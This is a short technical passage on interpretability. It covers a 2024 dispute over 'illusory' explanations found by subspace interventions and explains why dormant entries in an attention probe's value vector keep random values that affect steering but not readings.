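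Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues objected in a 2024 reply that even intuitive and correct explanations can count as illusions by this definition. They also argued that the illusions Makelov and colleagues found in practice came from how that group trained and evaluated its directions. The two-entry example shows that the problem can occur, so the dispute is about how often it does and what to call it.

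If an entry is 0 in all the activations used to train an attention probe, the data has no effect on the corresponding entry of the probe's value vector. If that vector was initialized randomly, the entry keeps its random value, or shrinks slowly if training uses weight decay. This doesn't affect the probe's readings, but steering along the vector would change the dormant entry of the activation. Averaging the value vectors of three independently trained probes reduces these random entries by a factor of about 1.7. Restricting the value vector to directions in which real activations vary removes them completely.
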